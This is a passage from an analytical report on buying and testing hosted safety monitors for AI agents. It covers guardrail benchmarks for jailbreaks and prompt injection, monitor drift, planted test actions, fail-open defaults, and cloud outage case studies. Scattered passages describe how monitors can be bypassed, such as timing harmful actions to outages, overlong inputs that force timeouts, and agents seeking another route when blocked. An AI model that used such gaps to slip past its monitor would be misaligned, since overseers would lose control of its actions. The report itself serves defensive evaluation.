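*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised products with general AI models that were asked whether a request was harmful. The tests used 990 direct prompts and more than 5,000 disguised ones, known as jailbreaks. The general models did better overall. GPT-4 caught about 87% of each kind, with a false positive rate of 1.5%. The best specialised product, NVIDIA's NeMo, caught 80% of the direct prompts and 86% of the jailbreaks, with a false positive rate of 18.9%. The researchers describe their results as a snapshot because developers update these systems often.

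Results were more mixed a year later. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a company that sells guardrails, tested 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. General models still handled jailbreaks better. The median specialised product flagged 50.4% of harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, against 14.2% for the median general model. But two specialised products did best on prompt injection, which matters more for agents. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The general models may have been at a disadvantage here because they were instructed to look for harm, not for injections.

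Sellers also run comparisons. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their company's DKnownAI Guard against products from AWS, Microsoft and Lakera. They drew 1,018 entries from eight public datasets, and human reviewers relabelled them as 852 harmful and 166 harmless. DKnownAI Guard had the highest recall, at 96.5%, and the lowest false positive rate, at 9.6%. It wrongly blocked 16 harmless entries, one fewer than the AWS product.

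Lakera Guard appears in all three comparisons, so its results show how far the choice of test can move a product's score.

| Test of Lakera Guard | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mariaccia and colleagues, direct requests | 77.8% | 10.1% overall |
| Mariaccia and colleagues, jailbreaks | 66.5% | 10.1% overall |
| Li and colleagues | 95.3% | 12.7% |
| Waibl and colleagues, jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |
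| Waibl and colleagues, prompt injection | 95.6% | 14.4% |

Two of the 2026 tests report the same recall for Lakera Guard to the decimal point, but one reports a false positive rate more than six times as high as the other. Waibl and colleagues counted harmless requests as harmless even when they were written as jailbreaks, and Lakera Guard flagged most of these. Li and colleagues used different harmless cases and counted a detection only if Lakera Guard reported high confidence. A customer whose users never write anything like a jailbreak would see a false positive rate far below the 81.9% that Waibl and colleagues measured.

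These comparisons mostly cover filters that read text, and Waibl and colleagues exclude agents performing tasks. The comparisons can help a customer choose a filter for incoming emails, but they don't show which product best evaluates an agent's proposed payment or deletion.

Commercial laboratories are only starting to test these products. NSS Labs (2026) announced in March that nobody had yet independently validated AI guardrails through standardised testing, and it released its own test method in April. Knowles (2026), in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*, reports that F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the laboratory's white paper on the subject. All three sell products of this kind, so buyers should check who pays for the tests that follow. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* describes 32 scenarios that no vendor commissioned, but they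 cover inputs, outputs and retrieved documents, so they too appear to be mainly about text.

Customers who rely on a platform's built-in protections often have even less evidence that those protections work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents it examined.

### How quality can change unseen

A good test result shows only how well the monitor worked on the day of the test. *Build vs Buy for Guardrails*, a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, asserts that every guardrail vendor changes its classifier without telling customers. It gives no data on how often this happens, but there is good evidence that the changes a vendor might make would matter.

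One such change is replacing the model behind the monitor. When Waibl and colleagues used GPT-5.4 instead of GPT-5.2 to detect jailbreaks, false positives fell from 15.9% to 12.5%, but so did detection, from 90.5% to 86.4%. A customer would probably notice fewer interruptions and think the monitor had improved. But moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 cut false positives from 25.6% to 14.4% with little effect on detection. A newer model may therefore be better or worse for a given customer, and its general ability poorly predicts which.

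Thresholds have a similar effect. Watcher's Lite setting uses a higher threshold in its first stage and a cheaper model in its last, and its catch rate for high-severity actions is 4.5 percentage points lower than the default's. A vendor under pressure to cut costs could reduce detection by this much without customers seeing an error message.

The monitor can also lose context, for example if the agent platform stops sending part of the conversation after an update. Apollo found that more context almost always helped its monitor, and that removing the agent's messages made the monitor worse. But Anthropic found that auto mode did worse on real overreaching actions when it could read the agent's messages and the tools' output. Anthropic suspects that the agent's account of its own actions biases the monitor's judgement. A customer therefore can't predict how a change in context will affect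 its monitor without testing it.

It is hard for a customer to detect directly that a monitor's underlying model has changed. *CertClaim* (2026) examines a related case, in which a coding-agent service secretly runs a different model from the one it advertises. In one of its settings, the best of seven existing detection methods caught 58.6% of the substitutions when limited to 1% false alarms. A monitor that returns only "allow" or "block" gives an outsider less evidence than a coding agent does. Checking whether the verdicts are still right is more practical, and it tests what the customer cares about.

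### A private set of labelled cases

To test a monitor, the customer needs a private set of recorded actions that it has labelled harmful or harmless, each with the context the monitor would normally receive. Past incidents and near misses make the best harmful cases because they come from the customer's own systems. Few customers have enough of them, so most will also need to insert failures into recordings of ordinary sessions, as Apollo did. The harmless cases should include some routine actions that look alarming, such as a nightly job that deletes old backups. It helps to have two people label each case separately, since a disagreement may mean that the company's policy is unclear.

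tianpan.co recommends sending the same fixed set to the live monitor on a schedule, tracking the results for each category of harm and raising an alert when one gets worse. *Open Security Benchmark* (2026), a framework for testing security agents, has users fix the version of the test set and change one thing at a time, such as the model or the context, so that they know what caused any difference. A customer can't freeze the vendor's side, but it can freeze its own. If results drop while the cases, settings and context stay the same, the cause is either a change at the vendor or chance. Running the set several times at the start shows how much the verdicts vary by chance.

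The software for testing a monitor can be simple. OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* calculates precision and recall from a file of labelled cases. A script for a hosted monitor would mainly need to send each case, record the verdict and compare it with the label.

Test cases can give misleading results, especially if an AI model wrote them. In the first run of their benchmark, Waibl and colleagues were suspicious when a small model from the French company Mistral caught 97% of harmful prompts and beat the other systems by a wide margin. A Mistral model had written some of the prompts. After other models paraphrased those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely moved. If the vendor names the model family behind its monitor, the customer should use a different family to generate test cases.

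The vendor also sees every case the customer sends and may tune the monitor to them, deliberately or not, so it is sensible to hold some cases back and replace others over time. The customer should replace any real passwords or personal data in the recordings with invented ones before the set leaves the company.

### Planted test actions

A private set checks the monitor's judgement. To check the whole system, a customer can plant a harmful-looking but harmless test action in a live agent's work. For example, the agent might try to email a file of invented customer records to an outside mailbox that the company secretly owns. The test also shows whether the action reaches the monitor and whether a "block" stops it. If the monitor passes the action to a person, the test continues until that person decides.

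The test must be safe even when the monitor fails it. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, the dangerous command was only text in the permission request, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. A company can get the same protection by adding a filter behind the enforcement point that discards test actions after the monitor allows them. The filter must recognise test actions by something the monitor has no access to.

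Planted actions also have to look real, because a monitor could block every test that uses a well-known fake address and still miss a real attacker's address. To avoid this, *AgentTrust* keeps its rules for made-up addresses such as evil.com and attacker.com in a separate file from the rules that customers use. Somebody in the security team should know about the test in advance, or a successful block may set off an expensive emergency response.

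### How many tests are enough?

If a customer plants 100 harmful test actions and the monitor catches them all, the true miss rate could still be about 3%. A monitor that misses 3% of such actions has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of catching 100 in a row, so the customer can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below roughly 3%. When a monitor catches every test action, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

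| Tests without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The same arithmetic applies to false positives, but ordinary work supplies thousands of harmless actions a day to test on, so the main limit is the number of harmful cases. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) reports recall of 68.8% for a guardrail tested on 29 labelled drafts. That figure is consistent with catching 11 of 16 harmful drafts, in which case the true recall could be anywhere from about 41% to 89%.

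The rule assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the harms the customer worries about. A hundred versions of one malicious invoice give much less evidence than a hundred different attacks. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack its agents with prompt injections, and none of 720 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. If these were 720 independent tests, the rule would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But they were 72 scenarios with 10 attempts each, and if attempts within a scenario tend to turn out alike, the limit is closer to 4%. The result is also weak evidence about auto mode in particular, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it.

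Detecting a small decline takes more test cases than most customers would expect. A customer that used new cases in each round would need about 650 harmful ones per round to have an 80% chance of noticing a drop in recall from 92.9% to 88.4%, the gap between Watcher's two settings. Reusing the same cases reduces the number needed, because the customer can compare the monitor's verdicts on each case between rounds. A small set can still reveal a severe failure, such as when a monitor stops receiving the inputs of tool calls.

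### Permission to test and to publish

Some software contracts include a DeWitt clause, which forbids customers to publish test results without the seller's consent. It is named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist in whose 1980s benchmark Oracle's database performed poorly. Customers can still test for their own purposes, but the clause stops them from pooling their results. Pooling would help most with harmful cases, because each customer has so few.

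Buyers of agent monitoring should look for such a clause before they sign. They should also check that the contract lets them send simulated attacks and show the results to their auditors and insurers. Without that permission, a vendor could treat the attacks as abuse of the service. If the contract also required the vendor to announce changes to its model, threshold or instructions, the customer would know when to run the private set again. The scheduled tests would still be necessary to catch changes that the vendor fails to announce or doesn't know about.

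## What should an agent do when the monitor does not answer?

An agent may get no verdict from a hosted monitor because the vendor's service is down, the network has failed, or the answer arrives too late or in a form the agent's software can't read. The enforcement point then follows a rule that somebody chose in advance, even if only by accepting a default.

A system that fails open lets the action run unchecked, so the agents keep working but without the monitor's protection until the fault is over. One that fails closed stops the action, so an outage at the vendor also stops the customer's agents. One that fails stale keeps using the last rules or settings known to be good.

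Failing stale can mean reusing old verdicts. The site tianpan.co recommends saving each verdict for a short time and reusing it if the same input arrives under the same version of the policy and the vendor's software. This suits text filters better than action monitors, whose verdicts depend on the rest of the session.

Saved rules are more useful for agents. At Apollo Research, they settled 55% of actions. A customer that kept a copy of such rules at the enforcement point could go on approving harmless commands and refusing forbidden ones during an outage. Errico describes actions, such as deleting a production database, that a fixed rule can always block because no context would make them acceptable. Only actions that the rules don't settle would have to fail open or closed. But saved rules go out of date. A copy made in the morning won't reflect a permission that the customer withdrew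 at noon.

### Copilot Studio's one-second limit

Copilot Studio gives an outside monitor one second to answer. When Microsoft launched the feature, a missing answer counted as approval. The setup page now has a "Set error behavior" option for late answers and errors. By default the agent continues, but an administrator can choose to block the query.

Microsoft's pages conflict on whether "block" works for timeouts. The February 2026 version of the setup page describes the new option but also has a note saying that the tool will run if no decision arrives within one second. Microsoft's developer guide also says that a late answer is treated as "allow", and it doesn't mention the option to block. A more recent guide from a vendor that uses the interface, CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, says that Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the administrator chose. This is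 probably how the product works now, and the note is probably outdated. An administrator who relies on blocking should still check this by connecting a test environment to a dummy monitor that passes the setup check and then waits two seconds before each verdict.

The time limit causes the most trouble for monitors that work in stages, passing doubtful actions to a slower model. The most difficult cases are the most likely to miss the deadline, and under the default setting the agent carries out those actions. A vendor could prevent this by returning "block" just before the second is up, but that wouldn't help when the agent can't reach the monitor.

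A rule can also go unenforced when nothing has malfunctioned. Copilot Studio accepts only "allow" or "block", so a CrowdStrike rule meant to remove sensitive text from a tool call can't do so. According to CrowdStrike, the rule only reports the problem and allows the call.

### Defaults in other products

Other makers have chosen different defaults. Cursor's *Hooks* explains how customers and vendors can attach scripts, called hooks, that run before an action in Cursor, a coding tool. Cisco's *Fail modes* describes DefenseClaw, which checks the actions of coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex through a gateway. Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise* covers the use of Model Armor, a filter for prompts and responses, with Google's workplace assistant.

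| Product | Default without a usable verdict | What the customer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | Action runs | Block instead, for each environment |
| Cursor hooks | Action runs | Block instead, for each hook |
| Cisco DefenseClaw | Action runs | Block instead, with separate settings for an unreachable gateway and an unusable answer |
| Claude Code auto mode | Action does not run | Users can switch to approving actions themselves |
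| Gemini Enterprise with Model Armor | Request fails | Let requests through instead |

In the two products that fail closed, one company supplies both the agent and the monitor. The other three are built to connect one company's agent to a check that another company may run. Five products are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible, because the maker of an agent platform would get the complaints if its agents stopped whenever another company's service did.

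Cisco defends its default by arguing that a brief gap in inspection is better than stopping a developer's tool while the gateway restarts. It treats an unusable answer differently because this probably means that somebody has misconfigured the gateway and ought to notice. It recommends failing closed in both cases only for regulated systems that serve several customers and cannot miss an inspection. Cisco's argument is weaker for a hosted monitor because a customer can't restart a vendor's cloud, whereas DefenseClaw's gateway runs alongside the agent and may be back within seconds.

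Claude Code takes the opposite approach. According to Anthropic, if its server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action and tells the agent whether a retry could help. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it ends the agent's turn. But it fails open when a helper agent finishes its work and the monitor isn't available to review it. Claude Code then delivers the helper's report anyway, with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

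The agent should know whether the monitor refused an action or failed to judge it. OpenAI has Codex report timeouts separately from denials and tell the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. Without that information, an agent might look for another way to get the same result, as happened in Ji and colleagues' tests when the usual command was missing.

A documented setting may also fail to work. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a report on Cursor's forum, a user describes a hook that was supposed to stop the agent from publishing code. The hook's reply was malformed, so Cursor ran the command. According to the answer on the forum, failing open was indeed the wrong default for security hooks. In *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, another user reports having set several hooks to fail closed. An August 2026 version of Cursor's command-line tool for Windows never ran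 them, and the agent read files that they should have protected. Cisco warns that DefenseClaw still has older settings, also named "fail_mode", that its hooks ignore.

Each of these is a single case, but they are good reasons for a customer to test what its agent does when the monitor fails. The customer can disconnect the monitor, delay its answer, make it return an error, and make it return nonsense, checking each time whether a harmless test action runs.

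### How much failure does 99.9% allow?

A service with 99.9% availability can be down for 0.1% of the time, which is about 43 minutes in 30 days.

If the customer fails closed, its agents work only when both the agent platform and the monitor are up. If each service is up 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are up 99.8% of the time (0.999 × 0.999), so the agents could be idle for about 86 minutes in 30 days. The idle time will be lower if both services run in the same cloud, because some of their failures will coincide.

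If the customer fails open, the agents keep working and some actions go unchecked. Take again a company whose agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, 10 of them harmful. In a 43-minute outage, they make about 3,000 calls. If the harmful calls are spread evenly, an average of 0.3 of the month's 300 would occur during the outage. A monitor with 92.9% recall would miss about 21 of the 300 while working normally. On these assumptions, the customer would gain much more from a better monitor than from failing closed.

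The weak point is the assumption that harmful calls are spread evenly. tianpan.co argues that monitors tend to fail during unusual traffic, which often accompanies abuse, although it gives no data. An attacker who could detect outages could also wait for one, or might be able to cause a failure, for example with a document so long that the monitor runs out of time or space. When a conversation is too long for auto mode to check, Claude Code either asks the user or doesn't run the action, according to Anthropic's documentation. In a product that fails open, the same trick could get a harmful action through.

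Failures can also be scattered. Suppose each call to the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of timing out, and a task takes 200 calls. The chance of at least one timeout during the task is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Each timeout would let an action go unchecked under fail open or interrupt the task under fail closed.

Retrying the request once removes most of this problem. If timeouts are independent, only one call in a million fails twice, and the chance of this happening at least once during the task drops to 0.02%. Retries help very little in a long outage, because the second request fails for the same reason as the first.

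### The delay from checks that work

Even a reliable monitor slows the agent down. At half a second each, checks on 200 calls add 100 seconds, or about 8% of a 20-minute task. A developer who publishes as cdot65 built hooks that connect coding tools to Palo Alto Networks' AIRS service, and says the hosted check takes about 600 milliseconds. Starting the local script brings the total to about 800 milliseconds, or 160 seconds over 200 calls.

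Local rules shorten the wait. If they handled 55% of the calls, as at Apollo, only 90 would go to the vendor, and the total delay would be 45 seconds at half a second per call.

An outage can delay an agent more than normal monitoring does. An agent that waits a full second for each of 200 missing verdicts and then goes ahead anyway loses 200 seconds and gets no protection. cdot65's hooks include a circuit breaker, a common device that stops calling a failing service for a while. This avoids the waits, but when the hooks fail open, the agent runs unchecked until the circuit breaker tries the service again. cdot65 accepts this, considering it unacceptable for an infrastructure fault to block a developer's work.

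### Choosing by type of action

That may be reasonable for a developer editing code on a laptop, but it would be a bad rule for an agent that pays bills. A single setting for all actions is either too strict for editing code or too lax for paying bills.

A rough calculation helps to separate them. Holding an action until the monitor answers is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *D*, where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *r* is the monitor's recall, *H* is the cost of the harm and *D* is the cost of the delay. In the example above, *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *r* is 0.929, so holding an average action is worthwhile if the harm would cost more than about 10,800 times as much as the delay. The customer has to estimate these figures for each type of action, because *p* in particular can differ greatly from the average.

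An agent reads files constantly, so holding every read until the monitor answers would stop its work. If the delay costs $5 in a developer's time, the harm would have to exceed about $54,000 to justify it. Reading an ordinary project file does not cause that much damage by itself. It can expose the agent to hidden instructions or give it information to leak, but the agent then needs a second action to do any harm. Reads can therefore fail open as long as actions that send data out do not. The exceptions are password files, which a saved rule should keep blocking, and web pages, which should be treated as sending data because an agent can put stolen data in the address it requests.

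An email to someone outside the company is different because the sender usually can't get it back. Most emails can also wait an hour. If the delay costs $2, holding the email is worthwhile when a harmful one would cost more than about $21,500, as a leak of customer records easily could. Errico proposes a "defer" verdict for unclear cases, which suspends an action until more information is available. The same treatment suits an action that has no verdict. The email would wait in a queue, and the monitor would judge it after the outage. Since Copilot Studio's interface only has "allow" and "block", a customer would have to build the queue into the email tool.

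Paying an invoice should fail closed. If the bill is due in 30 days, a few hours' delay does almost no harm, while money sent to a criminal's account may never be recovered. The chance of harm is also higher than for most actions, because outsiders write the invoices. If the monitor is still down shortly before the due date, someone with authority to pay can compare the bank details with those of earlier payments and approve the invoice by hand.

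Waiting can do damage, though, when an agent is disabling a stolen account or is halfway through moving a database. The customer needs to identify such actions in advance and either write narrow rules that let them finish or have someone on call to decide.

Products vary in how finely they let customers make these distinctions. Cursor has a separate setting for each hook, and a hook can be limited to certain tools or commands, so reads can fail open while network commands fail closed. In another of cdot65's designs, a failed scan blocks sensitive tools and those that write or edit files. In Claude Code, the file reads and project edits that skip the monitor can continue during an outage. Copilot Studio's setting covers a whole environment, the administrative unit that contains a group of agents. A customer could put its payment agents and research agents in separate environments, so that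 the first fails closed and the second fails open, but it could not treat two actions by the same agent differently.

### When people are the fallback

Passing unchecked actions to people does not remove the choice, because people can also review only a limited number. According to OpenAI, Codex sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than when users approve actions manually. If a monitor with that effect failed and every session went back to manual approval, people would face about 200 times their usual number of requests.

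At the company with 100,000 calls a day, a 43-minute outage leaves about 3,000 calls without a verdict. Even if saved rules settled 55% of them, people would have to review the other 1,350. At two minutes each, that is 45 hours of work, or 15 hours for a team of three.

The quality of the reviews would probably fall too. The paid testers in the Anthropic experiment caught few dangerous commands after 50 requests, and each member of this team would have 450 to review. Security staff who know that the monitor is down may be more careful than those testers, but would also be under more pressure to hurry. Errico adds that attackers can forge approval requests, so that a person sees one action and approves another. Hundreds of genuine requests would make a forged one harder to notice.

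A sandbox like the one Codex uses would reduce the number of calls people have to review. If 7.2% of the 3,000 calls needed a check, as in OpenAI's sample, that would be 216 calls, or about seven hours of work. Most of those could wait until the monitor was working again, so people would need to review only the few with a deadline.

The customer also has to decide what an agent should do when nobody answers, as may happen when it works overnight. When Claude Code runs unattended and auto mode has blocked too many actions in a row, there is usually no user to prompt, so the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with whatever else it can do.

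## How does one provider's failure reach many customers at once?

When a company runs its own monitor, a failure affects only that company's agents, but a vendor's monitor can fail for every customer at once. This is concentration risk, in which many organisations depend on one supplier and fail when it does. A specialist vendor may have fewer outages, so each customer may still be better off than with its own monitor. But a customer's bank and suppliers may lose their monitors at the same time as it does, and all of them will need help from the same support desk.

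Financial firms in the EU have to report major IT incidents to their supervisors, and these reports give some idea of how often other companies' failures cause trouble. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 incidents in 2025 and attributes 29% of them, or about 980, to third parties, including IT suppliers, infrastructure providers and other financial firms. The number of separate failures is smaller, because each affected firm files its own report and one failure at a shared supplier can produce dozens. The count leaves out about 15% of the incidents that firms notified, because their final reports had not arrived by the cutoff date. Most incidents were mild, but about 8% affected more than ten countries.

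These figures cover every kind of IT failure. The outages most relevant to agent monitoring began in a component designed to check something, as happened at Cloudflare, Google Cloud and CrowdStrike.

### Cloudflare: a bot filter that blocked people

Cloudflare carries and screens traffic for other companies' websites. As part of the screening, a model gives each request a bot score, which estimates whether a program sent it, and customers can write rules that block requests by score. The model depends on a file listing the traits it should look at. Cloudflare rebuilds the file every few minutes to keep up with new bots.

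According to Cloudflare (2025), the outage of 18 November 2025 began at 11:05 UTC with a change to database permissions. After the change, a query returned duplicate rows, and the file it builds at least doubled in size. The file normally lists about 60 traits, and the software that reads it had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded that limit and went out to Cloudflare's whole network.

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that handles each request, and the two versions failed differently. The new proxy crashed and returned error pages for traffic that depended on the bot check. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside Cloudflare, confirms that the errors arose when the bot check tried to evaluate a request. The old proxy kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers with rules against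 bots also blocked legitimate visitors, while customers whose rules ignored the score were unaffected.

In effect, the new proxy failed closed. The old one gave a wrong answer, and no fail-open or fail-closed setting covers that, because the software receives a valid score and acts on it. An agent monitor could fail in the same way. If a bad update made it rate every action 10 for severity, the agents would stop and somebody would complain. A rating of 1 for every action would let the agents run with fewer interruptions than usual, so the fault would be harder to notice.

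Cloudflare took a long time to find the cause. At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so each rebuild could produce a good or a bad file, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down by coincidence. They put a good file in place at 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

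### Google Cloud: a blank field in a policy

Every request to Google Cloud's programming interfaces passes through a system that checks whether the sender is authorised and within its quota. Service Control, a program in that system, failed on 12 June 2025. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's account of how it failed.

Two weeks before the outage, Google had added code for extra quota checks to Service Control. It released the code one region at a time, but the faulty part never ran during the release because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered Google's database, which copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control tried to read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again in every region.

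Google found the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the new code within 40. The largest regions took longer to recover, up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in one case.

Google's account mentions errors that mean a service is unavailable. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) found a wider range of failures. The same request could time out, return a server error or be refused, and tests of Spotify repeatedly returned "unauthorised" responses. ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control read a blank policy as "no permissions". If so, the software receiving these refusals could not have distinguished them from real ones.

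Google has promised to make Service Control fail open, meaning that requests will go through when its checks fail. This makes sense for quotas, where the worst result is that some customers exceed their allowance for an hour, but it would be dangerous for permissions, because strangers could read other people's files. Similarly, a check on an agent's computing time can lapse for an hour with little harm, but a lapse in the check on where the agent sends customer records could do much more.

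### CrowdStrike: a fix that could not reach the machines

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs on customers' computers, partly inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can block a malicious program as it starts, but a fault in Falcon can also crash the machine. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024) explains that the company sends out new detection settings several times a day.

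CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a miscount. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a type of detection rule with 21 input fields, but the code that fed those rules supplied only 20. The tests and the first few rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so the software never read it. On 19 July, a new rule checked that field, and the software read past the end of its list, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's validation program had passed the rule because the program was also written for 21 inputs.

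CrowdStrike's faulty file was live for 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it, because a machine that keeps crashing may not stay online long enough to download the correction. Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage* advised users to keep restarting until the download succeeded. If that failed, a technician had to start the computer in Windows' safe mode, sometimes after retrieving its encryption key. Microsoft's *KB5042429* describes a tool that automated the repair, but someone still had to run it on affected machines from boot media or in safe mode. By 29 July, ten days after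 the crash, about 99% of the usual number of Falcon installations were online.

A hosted agent monitor should be much easier to repair, because the faulty part is on the vendor's servers. But some products also run code on the customer's machines, such as Watcher's local program or a kernel hook. A bad update to that code could again mean fixing machines one at a time.

### Updates that reach everyone in seconds

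All three companies sent the faulty file or policy to every location without trying it on a small group first. Google and Cloudflare already released program code in stages, but they treated data and settings as safe enough to send everywhere at once.

A security company that learns of a new attack has good reason to update quickly, because it wants to protect every customer before the attackers reach them. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare changed a security tool to guard against a newly found flaw in React, a popular software framework. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the change took down 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Vendors of agent monitors will face the same pressure to update quickly whenever someone finds a new form of prompt injection. The benefit At-Bay describes, in which every customer gets a new rule as soon as one of them encounters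 a new attack, depends on fast updates.

Releasing an update in stages gives up some of that speed to limit the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent its rule to 1% of the 8.5 million machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the rest would have gone without the new protection for a little longer. CrowdStrike now releases such rules in stages and lets customers choose when and where to receive them. Google has promised to distribute its policy data gradually.

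Cloudflare finished a broader repair in spring 2026. Cloudflare says its new system, Snapstone, releases settings changes gradually and reverses them if errors appear. If a file that the software can't read still gets through, the software rejects it and keeps using the last good one. The product fails open or closed only when no good file is available. Cloudflare chose between the two case by case, depending on whether a reduced service is better than none, and bot scoring now fails open.

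A monitoring vendor could copy this order. It would keep its previous rules, thresholds and instructions so it could return to them if a new set caused trouble. Returning to a previous AI model is harder, because the vendor may depend on another company to keep offering it. The method works best when errors are obvious. An update that crashes the monitor will stop at the first small group of customers, but one that makes the monitor slightly too lenient may pass every stage.

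Cloudflare sends some changes to its free customers first. Buyers of monitoring should ask how early their vendor sends them changes compared with its other customers, since the first to receive a change get new protection sooner but are also the first exposed to any new faults.

### Why recovery outlasts the fault

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the AWS failure of October 2025 to the automation that maintains network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Two copies of this automation, which is not a checking component, interfered with each other and left the database's address record empty. Engineers restored the record in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted another twelve hours.

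Part of the delay came from a surge of work when the database came back. The system that starts new virtual machines has to renew a short-lived claim, called a lease, on each physical server it manages. Many leases had expired, and the system tried to renew them all at once. This overloaded it so badly that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. Google had a similar problem in its largest regions, where restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they all read from. At Cloudflare, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the customer dashboard after normal traffic had resumed.

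Agents could cause a surge like this at a monitoring vendor. If thousands of them are each holding an action and requesting a verdict every second, their requests will all arrive as soon as the vendor's service returns. The usual remedy is for each agent to wait a random and increasing time between attempts, but this makes quick retries, which help with scattered timeouts, less useful. Where a late answer counts as approval, as it does by default in Copilot Studio, an overloaded monitor may leave many actions unchecked even after the vendor announces that service is back.

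AWS's own safety checks also prolonged the trouble. Its load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, automatically stop using any server that fails a health check. New servers joined before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the servers were healthy, and AWS lost capacity it needed. Engineers solved this by turning off the automatic removals for about four and a half hours. A customer whose agents are stuck behind a faulty monitor will be tempted to turn off the monitor. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies that had made emergency changes, and these also apply to turning off a monitor in a hurry. They include who approved the change and whether there was a plan to undo it.

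An outage may also disable the tools people need to fix it. During the November outage, most customers who weren't already logged in to Cloudflare couldn't reach the dashboard to change their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's own test for bots. Cloudflare's security systems also kept some of its engineers from reaching the tools they needed. The company has since built backup access to 18 important services and rehearsed using it with more than 200 staff. Google took about an hour to post its first notice because its own outage had disabled its status page, and some customers received no alarm because their monitoring ran on Google Cloud.

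AWS customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. AWS had designed its support site to skip an account check if the check failed to respond, but the check responded with invalid data, and the site shut out legitimate users. A fail-open setting would not have helped customers on Cloudflare's old proxy either, because there too the system returned bad data instead of failing to respond.

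Before relying on a hosted monitor, a customer can therefore ask how to change the failure setting if the vendor's login page is down, and where outages will be announced. Both the control for that setting and the outage alerts should work when the monitoring service does not.

### The vendor's own suppliers

A fourth party is a supplier that the vendor depends on. The customer has no contract with this supplier and may not know it exists.

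Google's outage reached security products in this way. Palo Alto Networks' *App-ID Cloud Engine (ACE)* (2025) records a "major outage in all regions" of a service that receives data from the company's firewalls. The outage lasted about three hours, and the notice links it to Google's failure. Running the service in several countries, including Germany, Singapore, India and the United States, did not help because Google failed in all of them. The notice covers only this service and does not show that Prisma AIRS, the company's agent monitor, also depended on Google.

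The same fault also spread through Cloudflare, which lost several services that day for 2 hours and 28 minutes, including one that controls who can log in to customers' applications (Cloudflare, 2025). These services relied on a storage service called Workers KV, which ran partly on another company's cloud. ThousandEyes identifies that cloud as Google's. A company that had never bought anything from Google could therefore lose its login system because of a blank field in a Google policy. *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (Robinson and Trautmann) describes how Cloudflare has since rebuilt the storage service.

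Many agent monitors call another company's AI model, which adds an extra layer of suppliers. When Apollo Research launched Watcher Live, the default was an OpenAI model for the first assessment and an Anthropic model for the final decision.

Based on the split Apollo measured in its own traffic, an OpenAI outage would interrupt the check on the 45% of actions that fixed rules don't settle. An Anthropic outage would affect only about 6% of actions, but the first model found these actions suspicious, so they should include nearly all the harmful ones. If the monitor allowed these actions without the second model's check, the customer would lose most of the monitor's protection while 94% of its verdicts arrived as usual. A vendor could guard against this by using the first model's score or switching to another company's model, and customers should ask whether it does. Apollo's enterprise customers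 can also use models they host themselves.

Each supplier in the chain adds some downtime. If the vendor's cloud and two model providers are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three are up 99.7% of the time (0.999³). At least one is down for the other 0.3%, or about 130 minutes in 30 days.

### Outages at a model provider in 2026

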